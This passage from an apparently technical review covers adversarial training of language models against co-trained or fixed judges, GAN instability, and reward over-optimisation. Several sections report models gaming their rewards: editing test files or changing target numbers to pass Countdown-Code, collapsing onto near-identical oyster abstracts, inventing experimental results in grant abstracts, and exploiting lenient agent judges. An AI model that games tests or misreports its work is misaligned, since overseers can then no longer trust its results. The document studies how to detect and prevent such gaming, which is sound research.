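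Plain fine-tuning scored much higher still on formulas, 0.945 against RAL's 0.816. It also takes far less compute, since it needs neither a judge nor repeated sampling. Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning matters less for this task. If so, a developer with reference answers should try fine-tuning first and use a discriminator when the answers depend on reasoning that the references leave out.

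Multiplication and formulas also suit a discriminator unusually well, because each prompt has one right answer and every reference is right. In the formula D = p/(p + q), a wrong answer has p = 0, so its ideal score is 0. The right answer has p = 1, so if the generator finds it half the time, its ideal score is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. A perfect discriminator would therefore be a verifier, and the experiment shows that a language model can learn to approximate one from examples. The judge's scores fell as answers got further from the correct value, and this correlation was stronger for larger judges. A judge can apparently learn which answers are roughly right even when it has no room to work out a four-digit product.

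On Countdown-Code, the judge's prompt states that a valid solution uses every number once and reaches the target, and it also indicates whether the answer changed the test file. GPT-5.5 wrote the references, and Bou and colleagues discarded any that failed a programmatic check. Training on this task therefore used somewhat more than the "Reference Samples Alone" of the paper's title.

Larger judges worked better on Countdown-Code. Small judges stopped helping or made the generator worse, a 14-billion-parameter judge came close to the verifier, and a 32-billion-parameter judge matched the verifier after 4,000 steps. Chi and colleagues found no such benefit with GAD. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the smallest Qwen student's score from 48.9 to 47.8, and they concluded that the student and discriminator should be evenly matched.

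RARO and RAL also give conflicting evidence about what a judge needs. When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's reasoning, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as with fine-tuning. When they had the critic judge one answer at a time, accuracy fell to 36.9%. RAL's judge works without reasoning or comparing answers. The studies used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear whether a larger judge makes up for the missing reasoning or RAL's tasks don't require it.

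### Grant abstracts that pass for real ones

The grant abstracts are closer to the method's purpose because they have no verifier. Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter generator with a 235-billion-parameter judge on about 20,000 titles and abstracts. They showed evaluators a real and a generated abstract for the same title and asked which was generated. The fooling rate is the share of comparisons in which the evaluator mistakes the real abstract for the generated one. Random guessing would give a fooling rate of 0.5.

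| Source of the abstracts | Five language models, average | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Same generator before training | at most 0.04 | 0.44 |
| SFT | 0.04 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.00 | 0.21 |

All the experts had or were working towards a PhD in a biomedical field, and they could not tell RAL's abstracts from real ones. The margin of error on 0.55 is 0.09, so the result is consistent with guessing. The improvement over the untrained generator is less certain, because the difference of 0.11 could just about be due to chance if the margin on 0.44 was similar. The language models identified RAL's abstracts about two times in three, so there were still some differences that people missed. But the models were almost never wrong about the other sources, and the rise from at most 0.04 to 0.35 is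 too large to be due to chance.

A high fooling rate doesn't mean that a generator's abstracts are good. The untrained generator fooled the experts more often than three frontier models did, probably because the frontier models have a recognisable style and not because it plans better research. The training also rewards inventing results. Real abstracts usually cite preliminary results, but the generator receives only a title, so it has to make them up. The generator's abstract for the kidney nanomedicine reports that the treatment worked better in mice than bardoxolone methyl, an existing drug candidate, although nobody had done that experiment for this proposal. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the generator and the judge, which would at least let the judge learn to penalise abstracts that depart from them.

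### A fixed judge and 125 abstracts about oysters

Before the grant experiment, Bou and colleagues compared a co-trained judge with a fixed one. They asked an 8-billion-parameter generator for "a scientifically plausible research paper abstract" without specifying a field. All 5,000 references were medical or biomedical, so the generator could learn the field only through its reward.

In one run, RAL trained a 14-billion-parameter judge alongside the generator. In the other, it used Claude Haiku 4.5 with fixed weights as the judge. Haiku's task seemed easier because it was given each generated abstract next to a real one, and its prompt specified that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical. The generator received a reward of 1 if Haiku picked the generated abstract as the real one and 0 otherwise.

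The reward from Haiku rose steadily over 2,000 steps while the abstracts became more alike. By the end, 125 of 128 were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, and they described nearly the same study in different words. Two abstracts that Bou and colleagues print in full both describe exposing adult oysters to polyethylene particles for 28 days, and both give the average shell length as 57.2 millimetres. Each earned the full reward, although environmental toxicology is outside the field named in Haiku's prompt.

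With the co-trained judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical. Bou and colleagues measured the abstracts' diversity as the average distance between numerical representations of their meaning. This diversity fell at first, then returned to about its original level.

Haiku judged every pair separately. An abstract about oysters can look convincing on its own, and a judge that is never trained on the generator's output can't penalise it for resembling the generator's many other oyster abstracts. A co-trained judge can learn to penalise this repetition, because once the generator writes mostly about oysters, the word "oyster" becomes a reliable sign of a generated abstract.

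The two judges also differed in other ways, any of which might have contributed to the collapse. Haiku was a different model, had never trained on the references, compared pairs, and gave only a 0 or a 1. GAD's experiment with a frozen discriminator is better evidence that continued training matters, because both of its discriminators had the same design and learned from the same references.

### A discriminator combined with a verifier

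VARL multiplies a verifier's result by the score from a discriminator that is the same size as the generator. Damani and colleagues tested it on bug fixing, stories and Countdown-Code.

The bug-fixing experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and 22,000 faulty Python programs with human corrections. VARL raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests alone. But the tests-only training taught the model to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. The model trained with VARL made changes about as small as the human ones.

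For example, the models differed in how they repaired a Python program with two faults. The program discarded the result of sorting a list, and it used a bitwise operator where it needed exponentiation. The fine-tuned model fixed only the operator. The model trained only on tests replaced the whole program with another incorrect one. VARL's model fixed both faults and kept the rest of the program.

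The feature map, which limits what the discriminator sees, differs between tasks. For bug fixing, it removes only the reasoning. For stories, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, writes a short description of the plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. When the discriminator saw whole stories instead, it relied on their length, which made story length swing widely during training, and the stories scored lower on quality.

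The prompt for the description also asks Gemini to assess how coherent, engaging and original the story is, which adds information that the references don't contain. The discriminator therefore compares Gemini's judgments of the stories as well as their features, and this may be part of why the description works.

The verifier for stories was a fixed judge: the same Gemini model compared each generated story with a human one and passed it if it preferred it to the human story. For the final evaluation, Damani and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, with a different prompt. VARL raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 2% to 22%. Training on Gemini's verdicts alone raised it slightly more, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten. VARL's stories were much closer to the human mix.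 Stories are therefore the clearest case for a discriminator, because it prevented a large loss of variety and lowered the win rate only slightly.

On Countdown-Code, the verifier was deliberately flawed in that it ran the edited test, and one reference in ten exploited this. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on these references and then trained it further. When this further training used the verifier alone, the model cheated more than 96% of the time. Adding a KL penalty did not help, probably because an answer that cheats can share most of its tokens with an honest one. With VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while the share of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%. This nearly matched the result of training with a verifier that did not have the flaw.

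Multiplying the two scores was important because it kept the reward for cheating small. Suppose a cheating answer gets 1 from the verifier and 0.05 from the discriminator, while an honest failure gets 0 and 0.5. Adding the scores would give rewards of 1.05 and 0.5, whereas multiplying them gives 0.05 and 0. The cheating answer still gets slightly more, and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would magnify the difference. If one answer in a group of eight cheated and the rest failed honestly, the cheating answer's advantage would be 2.47 with that division. Damani and colleagues left it out, so the advantage would be only 0.04.

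### Why RAL and VARL report different amounts of tampering

Bou and colleagues saw little tampering with the test file on Countdown-Code, even though they used the same kind of flawed verifier in their comparison runs. They attribute the difference to Damani and colleagues having fine-tuned their model on examples of cheating. Khalifa and colleagues provide good evidence for this. When they trained eight models with a flawed verifier and no fine-tuning, only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating, and repeated the training. The cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose above 80%.

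The choice of model also contributed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Damani and colleagues used, was one of the two models that cheated without any examples. Bou and colleagues used a small Qwen3 model, and Khalifa and colleagues found that Qwen3 models were slower to start cheating. Even after fine-tuning on the contaminated solutions, Qwen3-4B cheated less than 20% of the time.

RAL's runs gave the generator even less reason to tamper with the test file. Passing the test earned nothing by itself, the references contained no cheating, and the judge was told in its prompt about any change to the file. VARL was tested under harder conditions, with a model that had already learned to cheat and references that sometimes contained cheating. So RAL's low tampering rate is not evidence that its judge resists cheating better than VARL's.

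VARL's 1% figure may also leave out one kind of cheating. Damani and colleagues count an answer as cheating if it passes the submitted test but fails the original one. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct didn't edit the test file, but changed the target number in its solution to one it could reach. If the original test reads its target from the submitted solution, such an answer would pass both tests and wouldn't be counted.

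### Whether the loop acts as a curriculum

In all these systems, the judge could learn superficial cues, such as length or favorite words, and the generator could learn only to imitate them. Bou and colleagues argue that once the generator matches the references in length, for example, the judge can no longer use length to tell them apart and has to find a deeper difference. On this view, the loop acts as a curriculum in which both models learn style first and substance later.

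The mechanism is plausible. Suppose length alone reveals an answer's source 95% of the time. A judge that uses only length can reduce its average loss from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.20, so learning anything subtler can lower the loss by at most another 0.20. When the lengths match, the loss returns to 0.69, and only another difference can lower it. The judge will learn whichever difference is easiest, which may also be superficial, and there may be a great many superficial ones.

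Bou and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence. The first is that larger judges and longer training gave better results. This fits the curriculum, but it would also be true if large judges recognised correct answers sooner. The tasks with the clearest gains also have answers too short to vary much in style.

Second, in the grant experiment the judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on old ones stayed high. The generator was evidently finding new ways to fool the judge, and the judge was learning to detect them without forgetting the earlier ones. But the pattern would be the same if the generator were only producing a long series of superficial tricks.

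Third, Bou and colleagues read some of the abstracts and found that later ones argued more coherently, with hypotheses, aims that test them and experiments to rule out other explanations. This is the most relevant evidence but also the least systematic, and one of the examples is not very convincing. The kidney abstract fooled all five language models and most of the experts. It states a hypothesis and proposes two aims to test it, but each aim begins with another hypothesis and describes the experiments only in general terms. The generator had clearly learned the form of a grant proposal. A more direct test would give judges from different stages of training pairs of abstracts that differ in one respect, such as whether the experiments could test the hypothesis. If the curriculum is real, later judges should be better at telling the abstracts in each pair apart.

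Results from the other systems give reasons for doubt. At the end of training, GAD's largest student still wrote answers a third longer than its teacher's. Showing VARL's discriminator whole stories made their length oscillate instead of settling. In bug fixing, a discriminator without a verifier taught the model to make small edits but not correct ones.

Bou and colleagues could reply that those judges were too small, since their claim about a curriculum covers only sufficiently capable judges, and their own small judges also failed on Countdown-Code. That may be right, but needing a large judge makes the method less widely useful. The judge that matched the verifier on Countdown-Code was nearly 19 times the size of the generator, and the one for grant abstracts was about seven times the size. A developer training the largest model available has no larger model to use as a judge.

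## Keeping the generator and the discriminator in balance

The proof that adversarial training ends with the generator matching the references assumes that the discriminator is fully optimized before every generator update. In practice, each model takes one small step at a time, and each step changes the best next update for the other. As a result, the two models can circle the matching point indefinitely or move away from it.

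### Why the chase need not end

Suppose every reference answer is the number 0 and the generator always outputs a number a. The discriminator holds a number b and gives any output x the score b × x, where a higher score means "more likely generated". The generator changes a to lower its score, and the discriminator changes b to raise it. With a step size of 0.5, and with both models using the old values,

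new a = a − 0.5b

new b = b + 0.5a.

At (0, 0), the generator matches the references and neither number changes. But from (1, 0), the pair (a, b) moves to (1, 0.5), (0.75, 1), (0.25, 1.375) and (−0.44, 1.5). The generator overshoots because b is near its largest value when a reaches 0. Each step multiplies the distance from (0, 0) by √1.25, or about 1.12. After about fourteen steps, the pair has circled (0, 0) once and is nearly five times as far away as it was at the start. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. With a step size of 0.1, one lap takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%.

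*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) proves that simultaneous updates in this game spiral outward from any starting point at any step size. If the models take turns instead, so that the discriminator responds to the new a, the pair in the example stays on a closed loop around (0, 0) without converging to it.

Earlier work proved that GANs converge near the matching point if the data and the generator's outputs are spread smoothly over the same region. In the example, all the references sit at a single point, so nothing pushes b back to 0, even when a is exactly right. Mescheder and colleagues argue that images are closer to this case, since realistic pictures are a thin slice of all possible arrangements of pixels.

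A penalty on b² adds the missing push toward zero. If b loses half its value at each step before the discriminator adds 0.5a, the pair goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), (0.75, 0.75), (0.375, 0.75) and (0, 0.56), and after twelve steps it is at (0.18, 0). A penalty twice as strong removes the circling. For neural networks, Mescheder and colleagues penalised the discriminator's slope, meaning how sharply its score changes when a real image changes slightly. They proved that training then converges if it starts close enough to the matching point, the generator can match the data, and the discriminator can detect any departure from that match. Adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs also damped the circling in the small example.

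The slope penalty is still used for audio, for example in *LLM-Codec* (2026), which applies it every sixteenth step. It suits text less well, because one token can't change slightly into another. The proofs also concern generators that follow the discriminator's gradient, which generators trained with GRPO don't do. They show why oscillation is a natural result of this kind of training, but they can't be used to predict when a language model will oscillate.

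### Four failures and how they look in training

A discriminator is too strong when it recognises nearly every generated answer and scores them all close to zero. The remaining differences between scores may be noise. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which magnifies these differences, but without the division they are too small to improve the generator much. A discriminator is too weak when its scores hardly depend on quality, so they give the generator no useful training signal. Forgetting happens when the discriminator trains only on the latest answers and can no longer detect a trick that the generator has stopped using. The generator can then use that trick again. In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few kinds of output.

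| Failure | Judge's accuracy on new answers | Generator's reward | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge too strong | Stays near 100% | Stays near zero | Answers stop improving |
| Judge too weak | Near 50% while answers are still poor | Flat or erratic | An outside measure shows no progress |
| Forgetting | Swings widely, sometimes below 50% | Swings the opposite way | Accuracy on old answers falls |
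| Mode collapse | Rises if the judge notices the repetition | Keeps rising if it doesn't | Diversity falls |

Accuracy below 50% means that the judge mistakes generated answers for references, and references for generated answers, more often than a coin toss would.

Mode collapse is the hardest of these to see in the curves. *Generative Models* (2026) describes a generator of handwritten digits that produces only convincing eights. The discriminator gives them a score of 0.5, and training stalls. If a tenth of the real digits are eights, an ideal discriminator would give an eight a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.09. A score of 0.5 means the discriminator has learned what an eight looks like but not how common eights are.

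*Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the discriminator's accuracy fell after each generator update and then recovered. The paper treats this as evidence against collapse, because repetitive outputs should be easier for a discriminator to recognise. That argument holds only if the discriminator can detect repetition, so it is safer to measure diversity directly.

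### Remedies

**Warm-up** means training one or both models before the adversarial stage begins. In GAD, where a student model imitates GPT-5-Chat, both models warm up for one pass through the data. Skipping the student's warm-up lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.7, which GAD's developers attribute to a discriminator that could too easily tell the student's responses from GPT-5-Chat's. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the score to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from plain fine-tuning, so starting with too weak a discriminator cancelled the benefit of having one. VARL, which combines a discriminator with a verifier, trains only the discriminator for the first 20 steps.

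**Skipping judge updates** keeps the judge from becoming too strong. *Right in the Right Way* updates VARL's discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest answers is below 80%. In RAL, Bou and colleagues used a running average of accuracy, with a threshold of 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. While updates are paused, the judge is effectively fixed, and the generator can learn to exploit it. RAL therefore allows at most 20 consecutive skips for multiplication and 50 for the other tasks. RARO, whose generator and critic are the same model, has no such threshold. Cai and colleagues instead adjusted each role's weight in the training loss, giving the critic eight times the generator's weight on DeepMath.

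**Replay buffers** reduce forgetting by mixing old answers into the judge's training data. RARO draws half of the critic's comparisons from everything the generator has produced so far. Without the buffer, the critic's reward swung sharply after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues infer that the generator was cycling through tricks that the critic had forgotten. Eventually the critic rated every comparison a tie, and learning stopped. The smallest model reached 35.4% accuracy on DeepMath without the buffer, compared with 41.3% for the full method. This was the largest drop from removing any component.

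VARL also uses half recent answers and half old ones, with the old ones sampled at random from the whole run. For the grant abstracts, a third of the RAL judge's training examples came from the last 500 batches.

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) tested replay in GAD's setting. They replaced half of each discriminator batch with past comparisons, so the discriminator did no extra training. The students' results improved by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points on average, depending on the student and the model that judged it. The discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers fell below 50% once, compared with six times without replay.

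Their analysis also shows a drawback of replay. Suppose that 80% of the teacher's answers are concise and that the student has swung to 20%. The ideal discriminator scores a concise answer 2.77 points higher than a long one. If half of the student answers in its batch come from earlier students that were concise half the time, the gap shrinks to 2.01, so the reward reacts less to the swing. (With only two kinds of answer, GRPO's division would cancel this difference. With more kinds, the gaps shrink by different amounts, so the advantages change.) But when the student reaches the teacher's 80%, the same old answers still leave a gap of 0.77 in favor of concise ones, and the student overshoots until newer answers replace them in the buffer. Replay thus makes the reward steadier but slightly out of date. Ma and colleagues prove that it brings the reward closer to the ideal only if the noise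 it removes exceeds the error it adds.

**Averaged judge weights** smooth sudden changes in the reward. For the grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues kept two copies of the judge, one that trained and one that scored. After each update, the scoring copy moved 0.5% of the way towards the training copy, so a lasting change in the judge took about 138 updates to have half its effect. Averaging filters out noise, but the delay can make circling worse. In the two-number game, suppose the generator responds to a running average of b that gives half its weight to the newest value. After four steps the pair is 1.72 from the matching point, compared with 1.56 without averaging. Bou and colleagues introduced averaging and replay in the same experiment, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

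**Tie rewards** help when the critic can't tell two answers apart. In most of RARO's runs, the critic earned 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so it did best to choose only when it was more than 55% sure. The generator received 0.6 for a tie instead of a random 0 or 1, which made its reward less noisy. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 38.6%. The exact tie rewards seem to matter little. When Cai and colleagues varied the critic's between 0.52 and 0.60 and the generator's between 0.2 and 0.6, validation accuracy stayed between 40.2% and 42.0%. However, a weak critic can default to ties. A critic that wasn't allowed to reason before its verdict always declared a tie, which left the generator with nothing to learn from.

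**Sharing weights** between the generator and the judge saves memory and lets each benefit from what the other learns. RARO's accuracy fell to 39.4% with separate models. But separate weights allow a larger judge, which is RAL's remedy when the judge is too weak.

Cai and colleagues consider all of these losses significant, but each accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. The 5.9-point gap for the replay buffer is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1.9-point gap for shared weights could easily be. The evidence for ties is only a little stronger than the evidence for shared weights.

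### The instability that remains

Training still oscillates with these remedies in place. In RARO's poetry runs, the rewards of both roles and the validation score swung back and forth, although the validation score rose overall. Damani and colleagues write that engineering reduced VARL's instability but did not eliminate it. RAL's fooling rate on the grant abstracts dropped several times before recovering, so the quality of the final model depends partly on when training stops. The judge's scores are a poor guide to when to stop, since they aren't comparable between rounds.

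In RAL, the generator's reward climbs while the judge's accuracy falls, then both reverse, which gives the curves a sawtooth shape. Forgetting can't explain this in the grant experiment, because the judge still recognised old answers. Bou and colleagues attribute the pattern to the generator finding new ways to fool the judge, but the rule for skipping updates may also contribute. The judge stops learning once its accuracy passes 75%, while the generator continues, so accuracy tends to fall until the judge's updates resume.

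### What accuracy near 50% means

When the generator matches the references exactly, no judge can do better than 50%. But an incapable judge also scores 50%, whatever the generator does. With equal numbers of references and generated answers, the highest accuracy that any judge can reach is

best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2,

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of |p − q| over all outputs. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If 80% of the references and 40% of the generated answers are concise, TV is 0.4 and the best accuracy is 70%. A real judge that reaches 70% on enough fresh answers therefore shows that the distributions are at least 0.4 apart. A judge at 50% shows nothing, because it may have missed the difference.

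Where a hidden verifier exists, it can show whether a judge's accuracy is near 50% because the generator has improved or because the judge is weak. In RAL's multiplication runs, the judge's accuracy approached 50% as training went on. With the smallest judge, the generator finished with 86.1% of its products right. Even a judge that caught every wrong product would then have been only 57% accurate, so accuracy alone could hardly distinguish a perfect judge from a useless one. The verifier showed that the generator had come close to the references. The judges' scores also still tracked how far wrong an answer was, which an incapable judge's scores would not.

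From around step 150, RARO's critic labelled about 70% of comparisons as ties. Many of these ties probably reflected the critic's limits rather than a generator that had nearly caught up with the experts. The smallest model solved only 41.3% of the DeepMath test problems. If it did no better on the training problems, at least 29% of all comparisons were ties between an expert's answer and a wrong one.

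Where no verifier exists, a stronger evaluator can find differences that the first one missed. The five language models did this with the grant abstracts that biomedical experts could not tell from real ones. Developers could check any co-trained judge in a similar way, by training a new, larger judge on the finished generator's answers and testing it on answers that neither judge has seen. If the new judge also scores 50%, a match is more plausible, though still not proven.

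Judge accuracy above 50% can be misleading too. On Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle, RAL's judges stayed above chance throughout, even though the best generator did as well as one trained with a verifier. Many different expressions can reach the same target, and GPT-5.5, which wrote the references, may tend to write different ones than the generator does. The judge can then tell a generated solution from a reference even when nothing is wrong with it.

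## How a generator games a fixed judge

Co-training is hard to keep stable, so many developers train only the generator and keep the judge fixed. The judge may be a reward model or an off-the-shelf language model with a prompt. This avoids the oscillation, but it gives the generator a fixed target, because the judge keeps overrating the same kinds of answers throughout training.

### What counts as gaming

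Reward gaming raises the judge's score without raising the quality that the score is meant to measure. To detect it, developers need a gold evaluator, a separate standard that they keep out of training.

Suppose a judge of grant abstracts overrates any abstract that names a statistical test. Before training, a few abstracts happen to name one and score too high, which is the ordinary kind of error every judge makes. If training leads the generator to name a test in every abstract, the judge's scores rise although the proposed research is no better, and the generator is gaming the judge. If the generator instead learns to choose tests that suit its experiments, the gold evaluator's score rises too, and the improvement is real.

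A developer can also choose the wrong goal and state it correctly. Someone who wants promising research might ask the judge to reward readable abstracts, and the judge might measure readability accurately. The generator would then write readable abstracts about mediocre research without gaming the judge. A more accurate judge of readability wouldn't help, and a gold evaluator that also measured readability wouldn't detect the problem.

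The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats gaming as a result of compression. People value many things in an answer, but a judge reduces them to one number, so very different answers can get the same score. The survey also cites a stricter definition, under which gaming occurs only if optimising the judge's score lowers true quality. The looser definition also includes runs in which quality stays the same while the score rises.

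### Why selecting high scores also selects errors

A judge's score combines the answer's true quality with the judge's error. An answer can get a high score because it is good, because the judge overrates it, or both. Choosing the highest-scoring answers therefore favors overrated ones, even if the judge is right on average.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed:

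expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error have equal variance, the fraction is 1/2, so an answer that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better, and the other 1.5 points are error. With a more accurate judge, whose errors have a quarter of the variance of quality, an answer with the same score would be 2.4 points better on average.

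With these errors, harder selection always yields better answers, though not as good as their scores suggest. For quality to fall, the judge must make some large errors that are rare at first. Suppose quality and error each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with one exception. One answer in 1,000 is of exactly average quality but contains a phrase that the judge always gives 10 points. The table shows what happens when a developer samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

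| Answers sampled | Chance that one has the phrase | Average score of the chosen answer | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The score rises with each row of the table, while quality peaks and then falls back to its starting level. Reinforcement learning can reach the same result with far fewer samples, because each update makes the phrase more common in the next batch.

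The judge is likely to make large errors on answers unlike those it learned from. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the generator will eventually write answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

### Errors that exist before any training

Some judges are inaccurate even before a generator is optimized against them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested whether language models share the judgment of experienced AI safety researchers. Ten researchers rated research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of these proposals. In each pair, a researcher who was strongly confident after discussing the proposals with a colleague rated one at least two points higher than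 the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these choices about 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

Even Fable 5's 60% could be partly luck. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would get about 60% right on average. But Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time, so some of its ability is probably real. The task is also hard for people. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and without filtering for confidence.

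Reversing the order of a pair changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, but a developer can largely cancel this bias by showing each pair in both orders. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the researchers' rubric in their instructions advised against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. A generator could exploit this bias by echoing the question closely in every proposal, regardless of the quality of the research.

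Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, found that model judges were biased against expert writing. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol served as both writers and judges. When asked which version was better, the judges chose the model's between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on the pairing. When they scored the sections against rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped to produce, the model's version scored higher every time.

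The rubrics were largely checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A model's section tends to restate material from the whole paper, so it meets most of the criteria, while a human expert loses points for leaving out material that belongs in other sections. Li and colleagues assume that the published section is better, which may not always be true. But they objected to the same fault in a smaller model's sections when they read sections written for their own papers without knowing which model had written which. A generator trained on such a rubric would learn to summarize the whole paper in every section.

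### How far a generator can push a fixed judge

To see how gaming develops during training, researchers have to measure true quality many times, and asking people each time is expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and measured the results with the gold model.

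The judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) when they sampled many answers and kept the best, and

d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the judge. In the first formula, α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly gaming cancels it. The peak comes at d = α/(2β) and has a height of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both. Larger judges had a smaller β. The first formula, chosen from tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, also predicted the results with up to 60,000.

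A KL penalty let the judge's score rise further at a given distance from the starting model but didn't change the gold score at that distance. Its effect was like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, so over-optimisation occurs even without a separate judge.

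More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the quality of answers as normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain in quality is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Even with a perfect judge, the gain is at most σ√(2K), so doubling this maximum takes four times the divergence. The gain is also limited because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the bound.

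Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each judge could produce closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Over that range, M grows 500-fold, but the square root of its logarithm grows by only 40%. For the smallest judge, log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

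In their theory, optimising beyond the limit neither helps nor harms, because an ideal judge gives unfamiliar answers an average score. A real judge's scores for unfamiliar answers are only estimates, and the generator shifts towards the answers whose scores are too high.

All these gold evaluators are themselves language models, so the curves don't show where people's judgments would peak. For tasks on a computer, a program can often check the result instead. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate a web browser, presentation software and an operating system. A model judged whether each attempt succeeded and supplied the reward, while a rule-based program checked the same attempts. The table gives the change in pass rate, in percentage points, over 75 training steps for three judges, each used with the same 8-billion-parameter generator.

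| Judge | Rise in judge's pass rate | Rise in rule check's pass rate | Judge minus rule check at start | Judge minus rule check at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | 17.7 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge, an earlier system, was stricter than the rule check when the agent's training began and far more lenient by the end. Its pass rate rose six times as much as the rule check's. A test before training would not have revealed this problem, because CUAJudge was then passing too few attempts. On new tasks, the agent trained with CUAJudge succeeded 25.1% of the time by the rule check, compared with 31.6% for the one trained with SeekJudge and 30.2% for the one trained on the rule check itself.

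One possible cause is that CUAJudge examines many screenshots at once. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues always included the screenshot that showed whether the attempt had succeeded, and added others from the same attempt. As they added more, the judge accepted more failed attempts. An agent might therefore win approval just by taking more steps.

The rule check makes mistakes too. On another benchmark, a person reviewed 71 attempts on which a model judge and the rules disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the model's verdict on 48. So some of the successes that only CUAJudge counted may have been real. But if the rule check made mistakes at a constant rate, that would not explain why the gap grew by 25 points.

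### A more accurate judge can be a worse reward

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether the more accurate judge also trains the better generator. The task was story writing, and all the judges and generators were Qwen3 models.

Raychev and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to indicate the better story in each pair. Its choices matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used the gold evaluator to label other pairs of human-written stories, and trained judges with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters on those labels. They used supervised fine-tuning to train short-answer judges to output only A or B, and GRPO to train reasoning judges to write out their reasoning before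 the verdict.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often at every size. Each judge was then used to train a generator. The generator wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and DPO made the chosen story more likely. The stories always came from the latest generator, so the pairs changed during training while the judge stayed fixed.

The gold evaluator compared stories from different stages and runs, and Raychev and colleagues converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The table shows how much higher the best rating was with a short-answer judge than with a reasoning judge of the same size.

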